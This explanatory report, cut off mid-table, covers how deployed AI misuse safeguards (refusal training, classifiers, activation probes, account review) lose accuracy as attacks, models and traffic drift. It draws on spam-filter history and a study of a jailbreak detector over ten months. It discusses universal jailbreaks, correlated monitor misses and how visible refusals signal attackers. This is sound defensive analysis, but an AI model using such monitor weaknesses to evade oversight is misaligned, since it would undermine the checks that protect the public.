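# Keeping deployed AI misuse safeguards effective as attacks, models and usage change

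## What deployed safeguards are and why their accuracy changes

AI misuse safeguards are the measures AI companies use to stop or detect harmful use of a model once it is available to customers or the public. The companies worry most about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical weapons, where a capable model might give attackers skills they lack. A safeguard may be training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, a second program that reads the conversation and can block it, a check on the person behind the account, or a later review of the traffic. All of these safeguards make mistakes, and they tend to make more over time even if nobody changes them, because attackers find new methods, the company replaces the model with a newer one, and ordinary users start doing different things.

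### The layers, and one request on its way through them

Companies start with refusal training, in which people or other AI systems rate the model's answers and the model learns from those ratings to decline harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes this training as the first line of defence but says it does not yet prevent all misuse. Companies therefore add safety classifiers, which are automated systems that read requests, answers or both and decide whether to block them. The paper describes these classifiers as now standard for the most capable models. Many are language models smaller than the one they guard. Others are probes, which read the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing each word) instead of its text, and so add very little computation.

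Suppose a user asks GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, to find the security flaws in a program and write code that exploits them. Professional security testers and criminals both do this every day, so the request is dual use, meaning it can serve beneficial or harmful ends. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the response depends first on the user's account. Vetted researchers in the company's trusted access programme get looser limits than the default for everyone else, but OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous categories of request.

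The model may then decline because of its training. Either way, a fast classifier checks only whether the conversation is about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. This one is, so it goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. Probes also monitor the model's activations while it writes. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

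A user who gets past these safeguards can still lose the account. Repeated attempts at this kind of work can push an account over a risk threshold, which leads OpenAI to review it more deeply, using automated and sometimes human review. OpenAI may then tighten the blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or ban the account. With GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, OpenAI also linked the account layer to the refusal layer, so the model itself can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

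Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses similar layers but handles blocked requests differently. Anthropic explains on a help page that its classifiers run on every request to Claude Fable 5, which it launched for general use in June 2026, and that most blocked requests can fall back to a less capable Claude model, with the switch shown to the user. Reviewing conversations later requires storing them, and users of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

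### Error rates, thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful requests it misses. Most classifiers give each request a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a request is flagged. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

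*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to choose a detector's threshold, which is to decide what false positive rate α is tolerable and set the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of the scores for a set of harmless requests. With 200 harmless requests and α = 5%, ten of the 200 score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also annoys more people with false positives. A small increase in the false positive rate can greatly increase the share of attacks caught. For one detector and one family of attacks, that share rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

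Some operators deliberately set a classifier to block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block), because one that shifts the boundary only a little gives access to material that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers larger than at any earlier launch. In biology it went further and at first blocked almost every query, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Operators who use a safety margin choose to block some of their users' harmless requests, so a high false positive rate does not by itself mean that a classifier has failed.

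Several imperfect layers ought to beat one, and they usually do, but by less than a quick multiplication suggests. If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.25%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. For miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between the misses,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

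At ρ = 0.5 the pair misses 2.6%, about ten times as much as an independent pair. The formula assumes that both layers read the same input, but the layers in a real stack run in sequence, and an attacker targets the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked a stack of seven safeguards around an older open model. In every case where the data were conclusive, more attacks got through than separate measurements of the layers had implied.

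Safeguards can miss the same requests even when no attacker is optimising against the stack. Karne (2026) compared every pair of seven monitors in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their failures were independent. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to keep their errors from coinciding, but the model's system card gives no figure for how well this works.

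### Rare harm in a large stream

A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of the harmful ones. How useful a flag is depends almost entirely on the classifier's false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False flags a day | Correct flags a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 95 | 0.25% |
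| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

The upper two rates are real ones, which Anthropic measured on its traffic for successive classifier systems, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The arithmetic behind the last column is Bayes' rule. If π is the share of traffic that is harmful, r the share of harmful requests caught and f the false positive rate, then

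share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Here π, the share of exchanges that are harmful, is one in 100,000. Let r be the share of harmful exchanges that the safeguard flags, and f the share of harmless ones it flags. Because π is so small, the share of flags that are correct is roughly πr/f, as long as f is much larger than π. Halving f nearly doubles the share of flags that are correct. Raising r from 95% to 99% barely changes it, but stops four more of every 100 harmful exchanges.

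So a difference of a third of a percentage point, which would look like noise in most test reports, means 33,000 more wrongly flagged exchanges a day. A human reviewer would read about 54 flagged exchanges for each harmful one at the lower published rate and about 400 at the higher. At either rate, if an operator banned accounts on a single flag, almost everyone it banned would be innocent. It makes sense, then, that OpenAI looks for repeated attempts and escalates in steps.

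A classifier can also become unworkable through a change too small to notice on a test set. If its false positive rate rises from 0.05% to 0.1%, it still passes 99.9% of harmless traffic, but it wrongly flags twice as many exchanges.

### Three kinds of drift

Let x be the classifier's input (a request, an answer or a set of activations) and y the correct label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The classifier has learned from examples with some joint distribution p(x, y). Drift is a change in that distribution over time. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) splits drift into parts by writing p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x). Some authors call every such change "concept drift", while *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) follows an older scheme that names changes in the inputs, the class proportions and the labels separately.

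Most people think of a change in the inputs, p(x). Attackers invent jailbreaks unlike any in the training data, and the classifier is less reliable on them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed detector missed more and more jailbreaks within months. Harmless traffic also changes as people get used to what a model can do and ask for more of it, which shifts the false positive rate even without an attacker. A model update changes the inputs to any classifier that monitors the model's side of the conversation, because the new model phrases its answers differently and its activations follow different patterns. This is why OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers afresh for each model.

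The share of harmful requests, p(y), can change while harmful and harmless requests each look just as they did before. Anthropic expects strong cyber capabilities to attract malicious users, so the release of a more capable model is an obvious time for this share to rise. If the 100 harmful exchanges in the example become 1,000, both error rates stay the same, but the classifier misses 50 harmful exchanges a day instead of 5, and about 16% of its flags are correct instead of 1.9%. An ambiguous request is also more likely to be harmful than before. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example, in which the same symptoms are more likely to indicate the disease during a pandemic. An operator who accepted the old threshold might reasonably want a lower one now.

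The correct label for the same input, p(y|x), changes when the rules or the world change. The medical survey gives the example of a chest X-ray pattern that doctors might have read as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 afterwards. For AI safeguards, the clearest example is a policy change. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had rewritten its biology classifier's constitution, the written rules on permitted and blocked content from which it generates the classifier's training data. The new rules exempted harmless uses in detail, and everyday questions such as what a lab result means largely stopped triggering the fallback. Training examples labelled under the old rules now train the classifier to give the wrong answer. This is true even if the questions were always harmless and only the margin moved, as Anthropic's description of the earlier blocks as false positives suggests.

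In cybersecurity, the correct label for a request can depend on what other models can do. After Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it wants the model to refuse to find software vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and that it regards those they can find as low risk. When a competitor releases a better model, the same request about the same code can change from one Fable 5 should refuse to one that is low risk.

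Piet and colleagues assume that p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input, stays fixed. This is sensible for the general-purpose jailbreaks they collected, because a jailbreak from March is still a jailbreak in December, but it does not carry over to dual-use requests near a policy line. Each kind of change needs a different remedy. New inputs call for new examples, while a changed share of harmful traffic may need only a different threshold. Changed labels require reviewing the old training data, because adding more data with the old labels would make the problem worse.

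### Why a test score expires, and the misses nobody can count

A safeguard's score from before launch is an average over a test set, and it describes live traffic only as far as that traffic resembles the test set. The resemblance can be poor from the first day. Tehabsim and colleagues set detector thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated collection of harmless instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector's actual false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four older open models it guarded. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate back to about 5%. On one of the four models, this also cut the average share of attacks caught from 96.5% to 57%, because the original threshold had achieved the higher figure while flagging more harmless prompts than intended.

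For a more realistic estimate, OpenAI takes past conversations with the old model, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and counts how many of the new answers break its rules. When it simulated GPT-5.5 this way, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of only 1.2. But the prompts still come from people who were talking to the previous model, and OpenAI cites drift in production traffic as one reason such forecasts can miss.

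After launch, an operator can at least monitor a classifier's false positive rate. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share that the classifier flags is close to this rate. Cunningham and colleagues got their 0.05% figure from a shadow deployment, in which a new classifier runs on live traffic without blocking anything.

Misses are hard to find. In the invented service, the classifier lets through nearly 10 million exchanges a day, of which five are harmful. A reviewer sampling these at random would read about two million for each harmful one found. The reviewer would also have to recognise it, and Anthropic warns that capable attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

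Companies therefore estimate the false negative rate on test sets they build themselves. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a set that combined borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, cases from the company's investigators, and synthetic examples. The set is deliberately hard, so the system could catch a larger share of live misuse. It could also catch a smaller share, because the set includes only the kinds of misuse that someone at OpenAI has found or imagined. A test that counts every catch equally also overstates what a classifier adds to refusal training, because some of the requests it catches are ones the model would have refused anyway. In Karne's experiments, at a false positive rate of 1% and on the version of his test set where the model answered the most requests, seven monitors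 caught between 4% and 55% of the requests the model answered. They caught the requests it refused 1.1 to 6.4 times as often.

Attackers also keep trying until something works and then use it, rather than drawing requests at random from a test set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds, with more inside information than a real attacker would have. In every round up to launch, it found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, each of which works across a class of harmful requests. It often developed them within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one, and the institute expected further testing to find more.

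## How spam filters and content moderation systems are kept current

Email providers used classifiers against determined opponents long before AI companies did. Spammers earned money by getting past filters, so they changed their messages whenever the filters improved, and providers had to keep updating the filters. Spam is easy to collect and share, unlike fraud records or private chats, so researchers could study closely how both sides adapted.

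### Spam as a moving target

Around 2000, researchers usually treated spam filtering as a static problem, training a filter on one part of a set of labelled messages and testing it on the rest. In *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), Fawcett objected that a filter on a real account faces a much harder problem, partly because the share of spam keeps changing. One user who measured his mail for a month found that spam made up between 32% and 90% of it, depending on the day.

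The two kinds of mistake also differ greatly in severity. A missed spam message is a slight irritation, while a filter that silently deletes a real message may deprive the user of something important. The programmer Paul Graham, whom Fawcett quotes, considered missed spam a performance issue and lost mail a bug. An executive at the filtering company BrightMail went further and said that losing even a little real mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because users then have to search the spam folder themselves.

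Fawcett put the changing share and the unequal costs into one number. If p is the share of mail that is spam, C_miss the cost of letting a spam message through and C_block the cost of blocking a real one, the number is

p × C_miss / (p × C_miss + (1 − p) × C_block).

This is the share of the total harm that would come from missed spam if the filter got every message wrong. If blocking a real message does ten times as much harm as missing a spam message, the share ranges from 0.04 to 0.47 in the month of mail above. A filter that catches more spam but loses more real mail could therefore be better than its rival on some days and worse on others, even though neither filter has changed.

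The content of spam changes too. Before a wave of scams about Nigerian bank accounts, the word "nigeria" was not a strong sign of spam. In April 2003 spammers mass-mailed offers of playing cards showing wanted Iraqi officials, and within months the words peculiar to that campaign had lost most of their predictive value. Other topics recur. Christmas spam presumably returns every year, so a filter retrained only on the previous month's mail would have to relearn it each December.

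Fawcett expected spammers to eventually get around any new filter. He suggested that operators could hide their techniques, deceive their opponents or update faster, and Facebook's engineers later did all three.

### The filter and the spammer as players in a game

Spammers change their messages in response to the filter, whereas ordinary methods for handling drift assume that the data change independently of it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) therefore models the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs.

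The classifier's operator gains from each correct decision, loses from each mistake, and may also lose something by measuring some features of a message. The adversary gains when a malicious message gets through and loses something with every change made to disguise it. The adversary disguises the message only if the smallest total loss from a disguise that works, W, is less than the gain from getting the message through, ΔU.

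Dalvi and colleagues used naive Bayes, then the standard kind of spam filter. It scores each word by how much more often the word occurs in spam than in real mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. In their experiments a delivered spam message earned the spammer 20 units, and in the simplest version adding a word cost 1. Suppose a message scores 6 points above the threshold and each innocent word the spammer adds lowers the total by half a point. Twelve added words get the message through at a cost of 12, for a profit of 8. A message 11 points above the threshold would need 22 words, which cost more than the delivery earns, so the spammer doesn't add them and the filter blocks the message. The operator can therefore stop spam by making evasion cost more than delivery earns, even if evasion is still possible.

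A filter can also anticipate the disguise. For each message that arrives, the adversary-aware filter works out which spam messages a rational spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and adds up their probabilities. The test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 real ones. These are the results when blocking a real message costs ten times as much as missing a spam message:

| Filter | What the spammer does | Spam missed | Real mail blocked |
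|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter, though unchanged, went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The recovery in the third row is impressive, but that filter was given the spammer's exact costs and method, and the spammer assumed that it did not account for the disguise. It still missed 70 more messages under the synonym attack than the ordinary filter missed with no attack. Dalvi and colleagues expected that people would always have to intervene regularly, because real adversaries are resourceful and do things that no model includes.

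They also ran the game for many rounds, and it never settled in the version where the spammer added words. The spammer added words that the filter treated as signs of legitimate mail. The next model, trained on that round's mail, linked those words to spam, so the spammer dropped them. The model after that was trained on mail in which no spam contained them, so it treated them as signs of legitimate mail again, and they became useful to the spammer again. Each model in this experiment was trained only on the latest round. Keeping old attacks in the training data is the obvious precaution, though this makes the training set larger and some of the examples may never matter again.

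### What user reports are worth as labels

An operator can update a filter only if someone identifies which of its decisions were wrong. In 2005, Sarah Jane Delany and colleagues built a spam filter that was simple to update. It stored labelled emails and classified each new message by comparing it with the most similar ones in the store. They corrected the filter by adding the messages it had just misclassified to the store, without any retraining. They also periodically reselected the words and other features used for the comparison, because new kinds of scam use words missing from the old list. Both kinds of update depend on correct labels, which in practice come from users.

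Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, tested how spam filters perform when users mislabel email. Filters that had won research competitions with perfectly accurate labels did worse when the labels contained errors, and some broke down. The remedies they tried worked against random errors but much less well against the errors that real people make.

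Data from a website called SpamOrHam show how often people make those errors. The site showed visitors emails drawn at random from a public research collection and asked them to vote spam, not spam or unsure (Virus Bulletin, 2006). *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) compared one visitor's label for each of 80,476 messages with the collection's own careful labels. Visitors labelled 10.5% of the legitimate messages as spam, but only 4.2% of the spam as legitimate. People may judge their own mail more accurately than these strangers' emails. But a "report spam" button may produce even worse labels, because the operator has to assume that every unreported message was legitimate.

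Bad labels also make it hard to tell whether an update has helped. Cormack and Kołcz calculate that if 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will appear to have one between 5.5% and 6.5%, while a filter with a true error rate of 1% will appear to have one between 5% and 7%. The worse filter can therefore appear more accurate. They suggest training filters on users' labels, errors included, because deployed filters receive those labels, but evaluating them against more accurate labels.

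Random labeling errors do much less damage than human ones at the same rate because they largely cancel out over thousands of messages. Human errors have patterns, such as people reporting newsletters they once signed up for, which a good learning algorithm picks up. Cormack and Mojdeh, in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance* (2009), showed the effect by training new filters only on the decisions of an existing commercial filter, which missed 6.64% of spam. With the false positive rate held equal, a naive Bayes filter trained this way missed only 0.29%, because it could not reproduce the commercial filter's mistakes and so averaged them away. A logistic regression filter, which did better than naive Bayes when labels were accurate, learned the mistakes too and missed 5.98%. When the starting filter was the open-source SpamAssassin, naive Bayes on its own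 did slightly worse than the filter it had learned from. Researchers have since tried a version of this self-training on jailbreaks.

A few good labels improved the logistic regression filter far more. It missed 0.04% when it could request labels for up to 1,000 messages that were hard to classify, 0.8% of the total. A simulated user supplied these labels without mistakes. In a second test, a real user labelled 1.4% of his own mail as he read it, and the filter again missed 0.04%, against 0.81% for a commercial webmail filter. Neither test measured how the method would do with thousands of careless users.

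Users can disagree about whether a message is spam without either being wrong. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examines messages that one person could reasonably want and another could reasonably call spam. Even the best possible filter does badly on these if it has to give everyone the same answer, so the paper adds a lightweight model of each user's preferences. Dual-use requests to an AI model pose the same problem, because relabelling them can't produce one answer that is correct for every account. This is a good argument for trusted access programmes, although an AI company has to consider who the user is as well as what they want.

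Users who report spam can also lie. A spammer with many accounts can mark spam as legitimate or report a competitor. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes weighting each report by the reporter's track record, so that a few reliable people can give early warning of a campaign and malicious reporters have little effect.

### Speed and secrecy at Facebook

By March 2011 Facebook was running 25 billion automated checks a day on what its users read and wrote. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the contest with phishers and spammers as a cycle of four phases. During Attack, nobody at the company has noticed the attack. During Detect, the company has noticed it and is preparing a response. During Defense, the response is working and the attacker has not yet noticed. During Mutate, the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around the response. The company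 wants Attack and Detect to be as short as possible, and Defense and Mutate to be as long as possible.

Speed can therefore matter more than accuracy. Stein and colleagues prefer a classifier with a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack has reached 1,000 users, to one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it has reached 100,000. In one phishing attack they graphed, the attackers started with a small set of hijacked accounts and used each to trick its owner's friends into giving up theirs. Facebook's system detected the attack in the eighth hour, and the volume fell as the company returned accounts to their owners. If the company had spent another day improving the classifier, the attack would have kept growing exponentially and the training examples would have gone out of date.

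Much of the engineering went into cutting this delay. At first, engineers adding a feature to a classifier had to write, review and test code, then send it to thousands of machines. Facebook's engineers built a small programming language that let them load new features and rules into running classifiers. They also built separate ways of gathering evidence at different speeds. Simple counts, such as how often users had posted a link in the past hour, updated within 15 milliseconds, while features that needed a full day of posts from everyone took up to a day.

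Stein and colleagues wanted features that are hard for the attacker to change. Rewording a message takes almost no effort, but getting a new network address for each hijacked account means renting or building a network of infected computers. Using such features raises W, which in the model by Dalvi and colleagues represents how hard a feature is for the attacker to change. Such a feature may be the better choice even if it improves accuracy less at first, because it keeps working longer.

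Facebook also hid its responses from attackers. A suspected phisher could still see his own messages on the site, but his targets could not, so he couldn't detect the block from his own account. AI companies can't easily copy this, because a refusal shows the attacker that the attempt failed, and he can try again within seconds. The visible fallback on Fable 5 is fair to the many people it interrupts by mistake, but it also gives attackers a clear signal. An operator could secretly give worse answers to suspicious requests, but with a high false positive rate this would mislead many honest users, some of whom might rely on the answers. Later layers seem easier to hide, since a user need not know which of his requests raised his account's risk score, or by how much.

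Even without new attacks, a new product or interface change at Facebook could stop a model from working properly by changing the meaning of a feature the model relied on. Engineers therefore monitored each model's quality and retrained it when necessary. To measure whether a response worked, they withheld it from a small group of users and compared the results. For example, if the classifier labelled certain friend requests as unwanted, they could check whether people in that group actually rejected them.

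### Choosing which live traffic to label

OpenAI faced the same problems when it built a classifier for sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm content in its models' text inputs and outputs. Public datasets did not represent its traffic well, because the texts in its traffic were longer and in a different format. Some categories were also very rare. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so labelling random samples would have been slow and expensive. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop OpenAI used instead.

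One team updated its moderation classifier in repeated rounds. It took a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information, and scored every text with the current classifier. People then labelled a mix of texts: some chosen at random, some with scores above a threshold, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least sure. The team trained a new classifier with these labels and started again. In a test of the method, each round scored 500,000 texts and selected about 2,000. About 40% of the selected texts were undesired, compared with 3.4% of a random selection. For hateful threats, the share rose from 0.03% to 0.67%, or about 13 examples in a batch of 2,000, whereas a random batch would usually contain one or none.

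Texts with high scores mostly repeat patterns the classifier has already learned, though they do reveal its false positives. Texts with scores near 0.5 help refine the boundary between harmful and harmless. Only the random sample can include a new kind of harmful text that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. The random sample also keeps some of the training data in the same proportions as real traffic.

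The labels also needed maintenance. The team met regularly with labellers to settle borderline cases, then rewrote the instructions. To check a labeller's work, they reviewed ten texts per category that the labeller had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier considered probably undesired. They did not use simple agreement because nearly all texts are harmless, so a labeller who never flagged anything would score very well. From time to time, they also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used it to score the other. Where model and label disagreed, someone checked a sample, and if more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, the team relabelled all the disputed texts. This procedure finds isolated mistakes but would probably miss errors that labellers make consistently, since both models would learn them. For the same reason, it can't replace a full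 review after a policy change.

Synthetic data helped when the team used it to correct a known fault. An early version confidently classified the bare phrase "black women" as hateful. The team wrote templates for insulting sentences and filled in either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a blanket, which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the classifier's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but lowered its score on very graphic violence from 0.165 to 0.093. Performance fell when the team generated a much larger synthetic set, twice the size of the labelled data, and relied on the generator's labels. Real traffic helped most. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from it raised the score on hateful content from 0.551 to 0.843.

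People at OpenAI also red-teamed each new version before release. They found, for example, that a "#" sign raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. Markov and colleagues thought this testing was too laborious to scale and planned to build a regular pipeline for it, like the one they had for labelling.

### What appeals reveal about errors

Platforms get another set of labels from users who appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act, the main European law on online platforms, requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, how many complaints they receive about their decisions, and how many they reverse. Since July 2025 they have had to collect these figures in a common format, but reversal rates may still not be a fair way to rank companies.

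The share of appealed removals that a platform reverses doesn't measure how often its classifier is wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 15,000. The reversal rate is 30%, but it covers only the removals that users appealed. If the reversals were right, at least 1.5% of all removals were wrong, and the true figure could be many times higher. If the platform then makes appealing easier, more people with weak cases will probably appeal, and the reversal rate may fall even though the classifier hasn't changed. To estimate the error rate, someone has to check a random sample of removals. Appeals are more useful as a source of individual examples and as a warning of a possible problem when they suddenly rise for one category after an update.

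The law also lets people who reported a post appeal if the platform leaves it up, so appeals can expose missed violations as well as wrongful removals. This works because people other than the author can see the post.

### How far the comparison with AI misuse goes

An AI company hears from users about its classifier's false positives but about almost none of its misses. People complain when the model refuses their harmless requests, but a user who gets dangerous instructions has good reason not to report it, and nobody outside the conversation sees it. The victim of a cyberattack, for example, sees the attack but not the request that helped to produce it. If the company retrained its classifier only on complaints, nearly every correction would make the classifier more permissive. Some complaints will also come from attackers posing as researchers, so the company has the same reason as an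 email provider to weigh each report by the reporter's record. Reports of misses have to come from people whose job is to find them, such as red-teamers and investigators.

The costs are the other way round too. To keep expected costs as low as possible, an operator should block a message when the probability that it is harmful exceeds

C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If blocking a real email is ten times as bad as missing a spam message, the filter should block only when it is at least 91% sure the message is spam. If missing a request for help with a biological weapon is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, the classifier should block when the probability of misuse is only about 0.1%, even though almost every request near that threshold is harmless. The 1,000 figure is invented, and many people would put it higher. This is the reasoning behind a safety margin. Graham's rule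 for spam, which treats every false positive as a bug, would therefore be a poor rule for a biology classifier, though refusing a thousand researchers does harm that the operator still has to count.

The rarity of harmful exchanges is a harder problem for the data loop. In the invented service from earlier, where one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a random batch of 2,000 would contain a harmful one about once in fifty batches. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a batch of 2,000 flagged exchanges would contain about 37 harmful ones, but the classifier has already caught all of those. For severe misuse, the loop is therefore good for finding false positives and improving the boundary, but it finds few misses. Synthetic examples and red-teaming have to supply most of the harmful data. The operator can't easily check these against real attacks, so the careful labelling that Markov and colleagues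 describe matters even more. Their experience with the large, unchecked synthetic set is a reason for caution, although they used GPT-3 and generators have improved enormously since then.

Making attacks harder also deters spammers more than it deters people who want to misuse AI to build a weapon. A spammer sends millions of messages and earns very little from each, so a small extra cost per message can ruin the business. Someone who wants to build a weapon may need only one good answer, and may value it so highly that almost any disguise is worth the effort. In the game, ΔU is then so large that W hardly affects the decision to attack. Making attacks harder still limits who can succeed, because most people lack the skill, patience or money for a difficult attack. Features that are hard to change therefore remain useful, and an account's history is harder to change than the wording of a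 request. Banning an account after a failed attempt makes the next attempt harder, as long as new accounts are not cheap or easy to get.

Fast updates mainly prevent attacks that follow the first successful one. Facebook could stop a phishing attack in its eighth hour and still protect most of its users, but an AI company that blocks a jailbreak the next day can't take back the answer its model already gave. Fast updates help more when a universal jailbreak spreads online, because blocking it sooner prevents further use, as with a spam campaign. An AI company can therefore borrow Facebook's method of loading new rules without a restart, but it also needs to find weaknesses before attackers do, because it can't rely on learning from the first wave of victims as Facebook did.

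Facebook withheld a safeguard on friend requests from some users to measure its effect, but doing the same with a safeguard against biological weapons misuse would be reckless. Shadow deployment is a partial substitute. It can measure false positives and also show which exchanges only the old or only the new classifier would have stopped. Those exchanges are good candidates for human review.

Most of these differences are smaller for AI misuse that resembles ordinary spam, such as writing scam messages in bulk. This misuse is frequent, many targets can recognise and report the messages, and one more scam is rarely a catastrophe. An operator could match reported messages to the accounts that generated them and run a feedback loop much like the one email providers use. Rare, severe cases need separate test sets and thresholds, because scams would so outnumber them in an average over all traffic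 that a complete failure on biological weapons would barely change the score.

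## A jailbreak detector tested over ten months, and alarms for drift

AI companies rarely hear about the jailbreaks that work, so they need another way to find out how fast a safety classifier is losing accuracy. They also want to keep the classifier current without paying people to label large amounts of traffic. Piet and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, built a dataset for measuring the loss of accuracy and tested two ways of keeping up with new jailbreaks. In 2026 other researchers tried a less ambitious method, using alarms that go off when the traffic changes and need no labels.

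### How the jailbreaks got their dates

The JailbreaksOverTime dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Piet and colleagues combined three public sources to build it because privacy rules out using an AI company's own traffic, which would have been better.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. The Internet Archive had saved 188 snapshots of the votes, covering 76 jailbreaks that fitted the study. Votes don't show who used which jailbreak on which day, so Piet and colleagues simulated usage. They treated the day a jailbreak drew the most votes as the day it appeared, then simulated ten uses for every day of the period, each equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user. Novices favor popular jailbreaks, choosing each with probability proportional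 to its net votes v. Experienced users favor jailbreaks that are gaining votes quickly, choosing each with probability proportional to the rate of gain, dv/dt.

Suppose jailbreak A has 300 votes and gains 2 a day, while jailbreak B has 100 votes and gains 18 a day. Novices choose A 75% of the time, and experienced users choose B 90% of the time. If each group accounts for half of the simulated uses, B is chosen in 57.5% of them, even though A has three times as many votes.

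The other 900 or so jailbreaks came with real dates, from an existing collection of prompts that people had shared on forums and prompt-sharing sites. The labels in that collection were poor. Of 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks, only about a third were universal jailbreaks, and finding them took a lot of reading by hand. Most of these jailbreaks had no harmful request attached, so the team gave each one a different request to stop a detector from memorising common requests. The harmless prompts are real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. To clean them, the team ran every prompt through a small model, read the 1,200 whose answers a moderation tool flagged, and found 54 more jailbreaks.

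People really wrote these jailbreaks, but most of the timing is reconstructed. The simulation also draws about 3,000 times from only 76 texts, so each text appears about forty times on average, with different requests attached. Some repetition is realistic because people copy jailbreaks from each other, but it favours a detector that can learn a jailbreak from a single example.

### What happened to the detector nobody updated

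Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of labelled prompts and did not update it during the other nine. The detector was a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a small open model from Meta, and its only input was the user's prompt. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% at the end.

The detector was letting through more than 25 times as many jailbreaks as before, although catching 94.5% of them may still sound good. The loss is also easier to overlook at a looser threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector missed only 2.5% in the last month, because some of the newer jailbreaks scored high enough to be flagged at that threshold but not at the strict one.

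The direction of the trend is more certain than its exact slope. A false positive rate of 0.1% allows at most 20 false positives in the whole dataset, and about two in a typical month, so a few unusual harmless prompts can move the threshold. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the fixed detector's average catch rate had a margin of about two percentage points either way.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

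People labelled only the first month of prompts. After that, the detector labelled each week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. At the end of the week, the team added those prompts to the training set, treated the detector's labels as correct, and trained a new detector on everything so far to label the next week's prompts. This method, called self-training, needs no further human labels. For comparison, the team also retrained with the correct label for every prompt, which no operator could afford.

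These are the shares of jailbreaks missed over the test period:

| Labelled data at the start | Retraining | False positive rate | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | weekly | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
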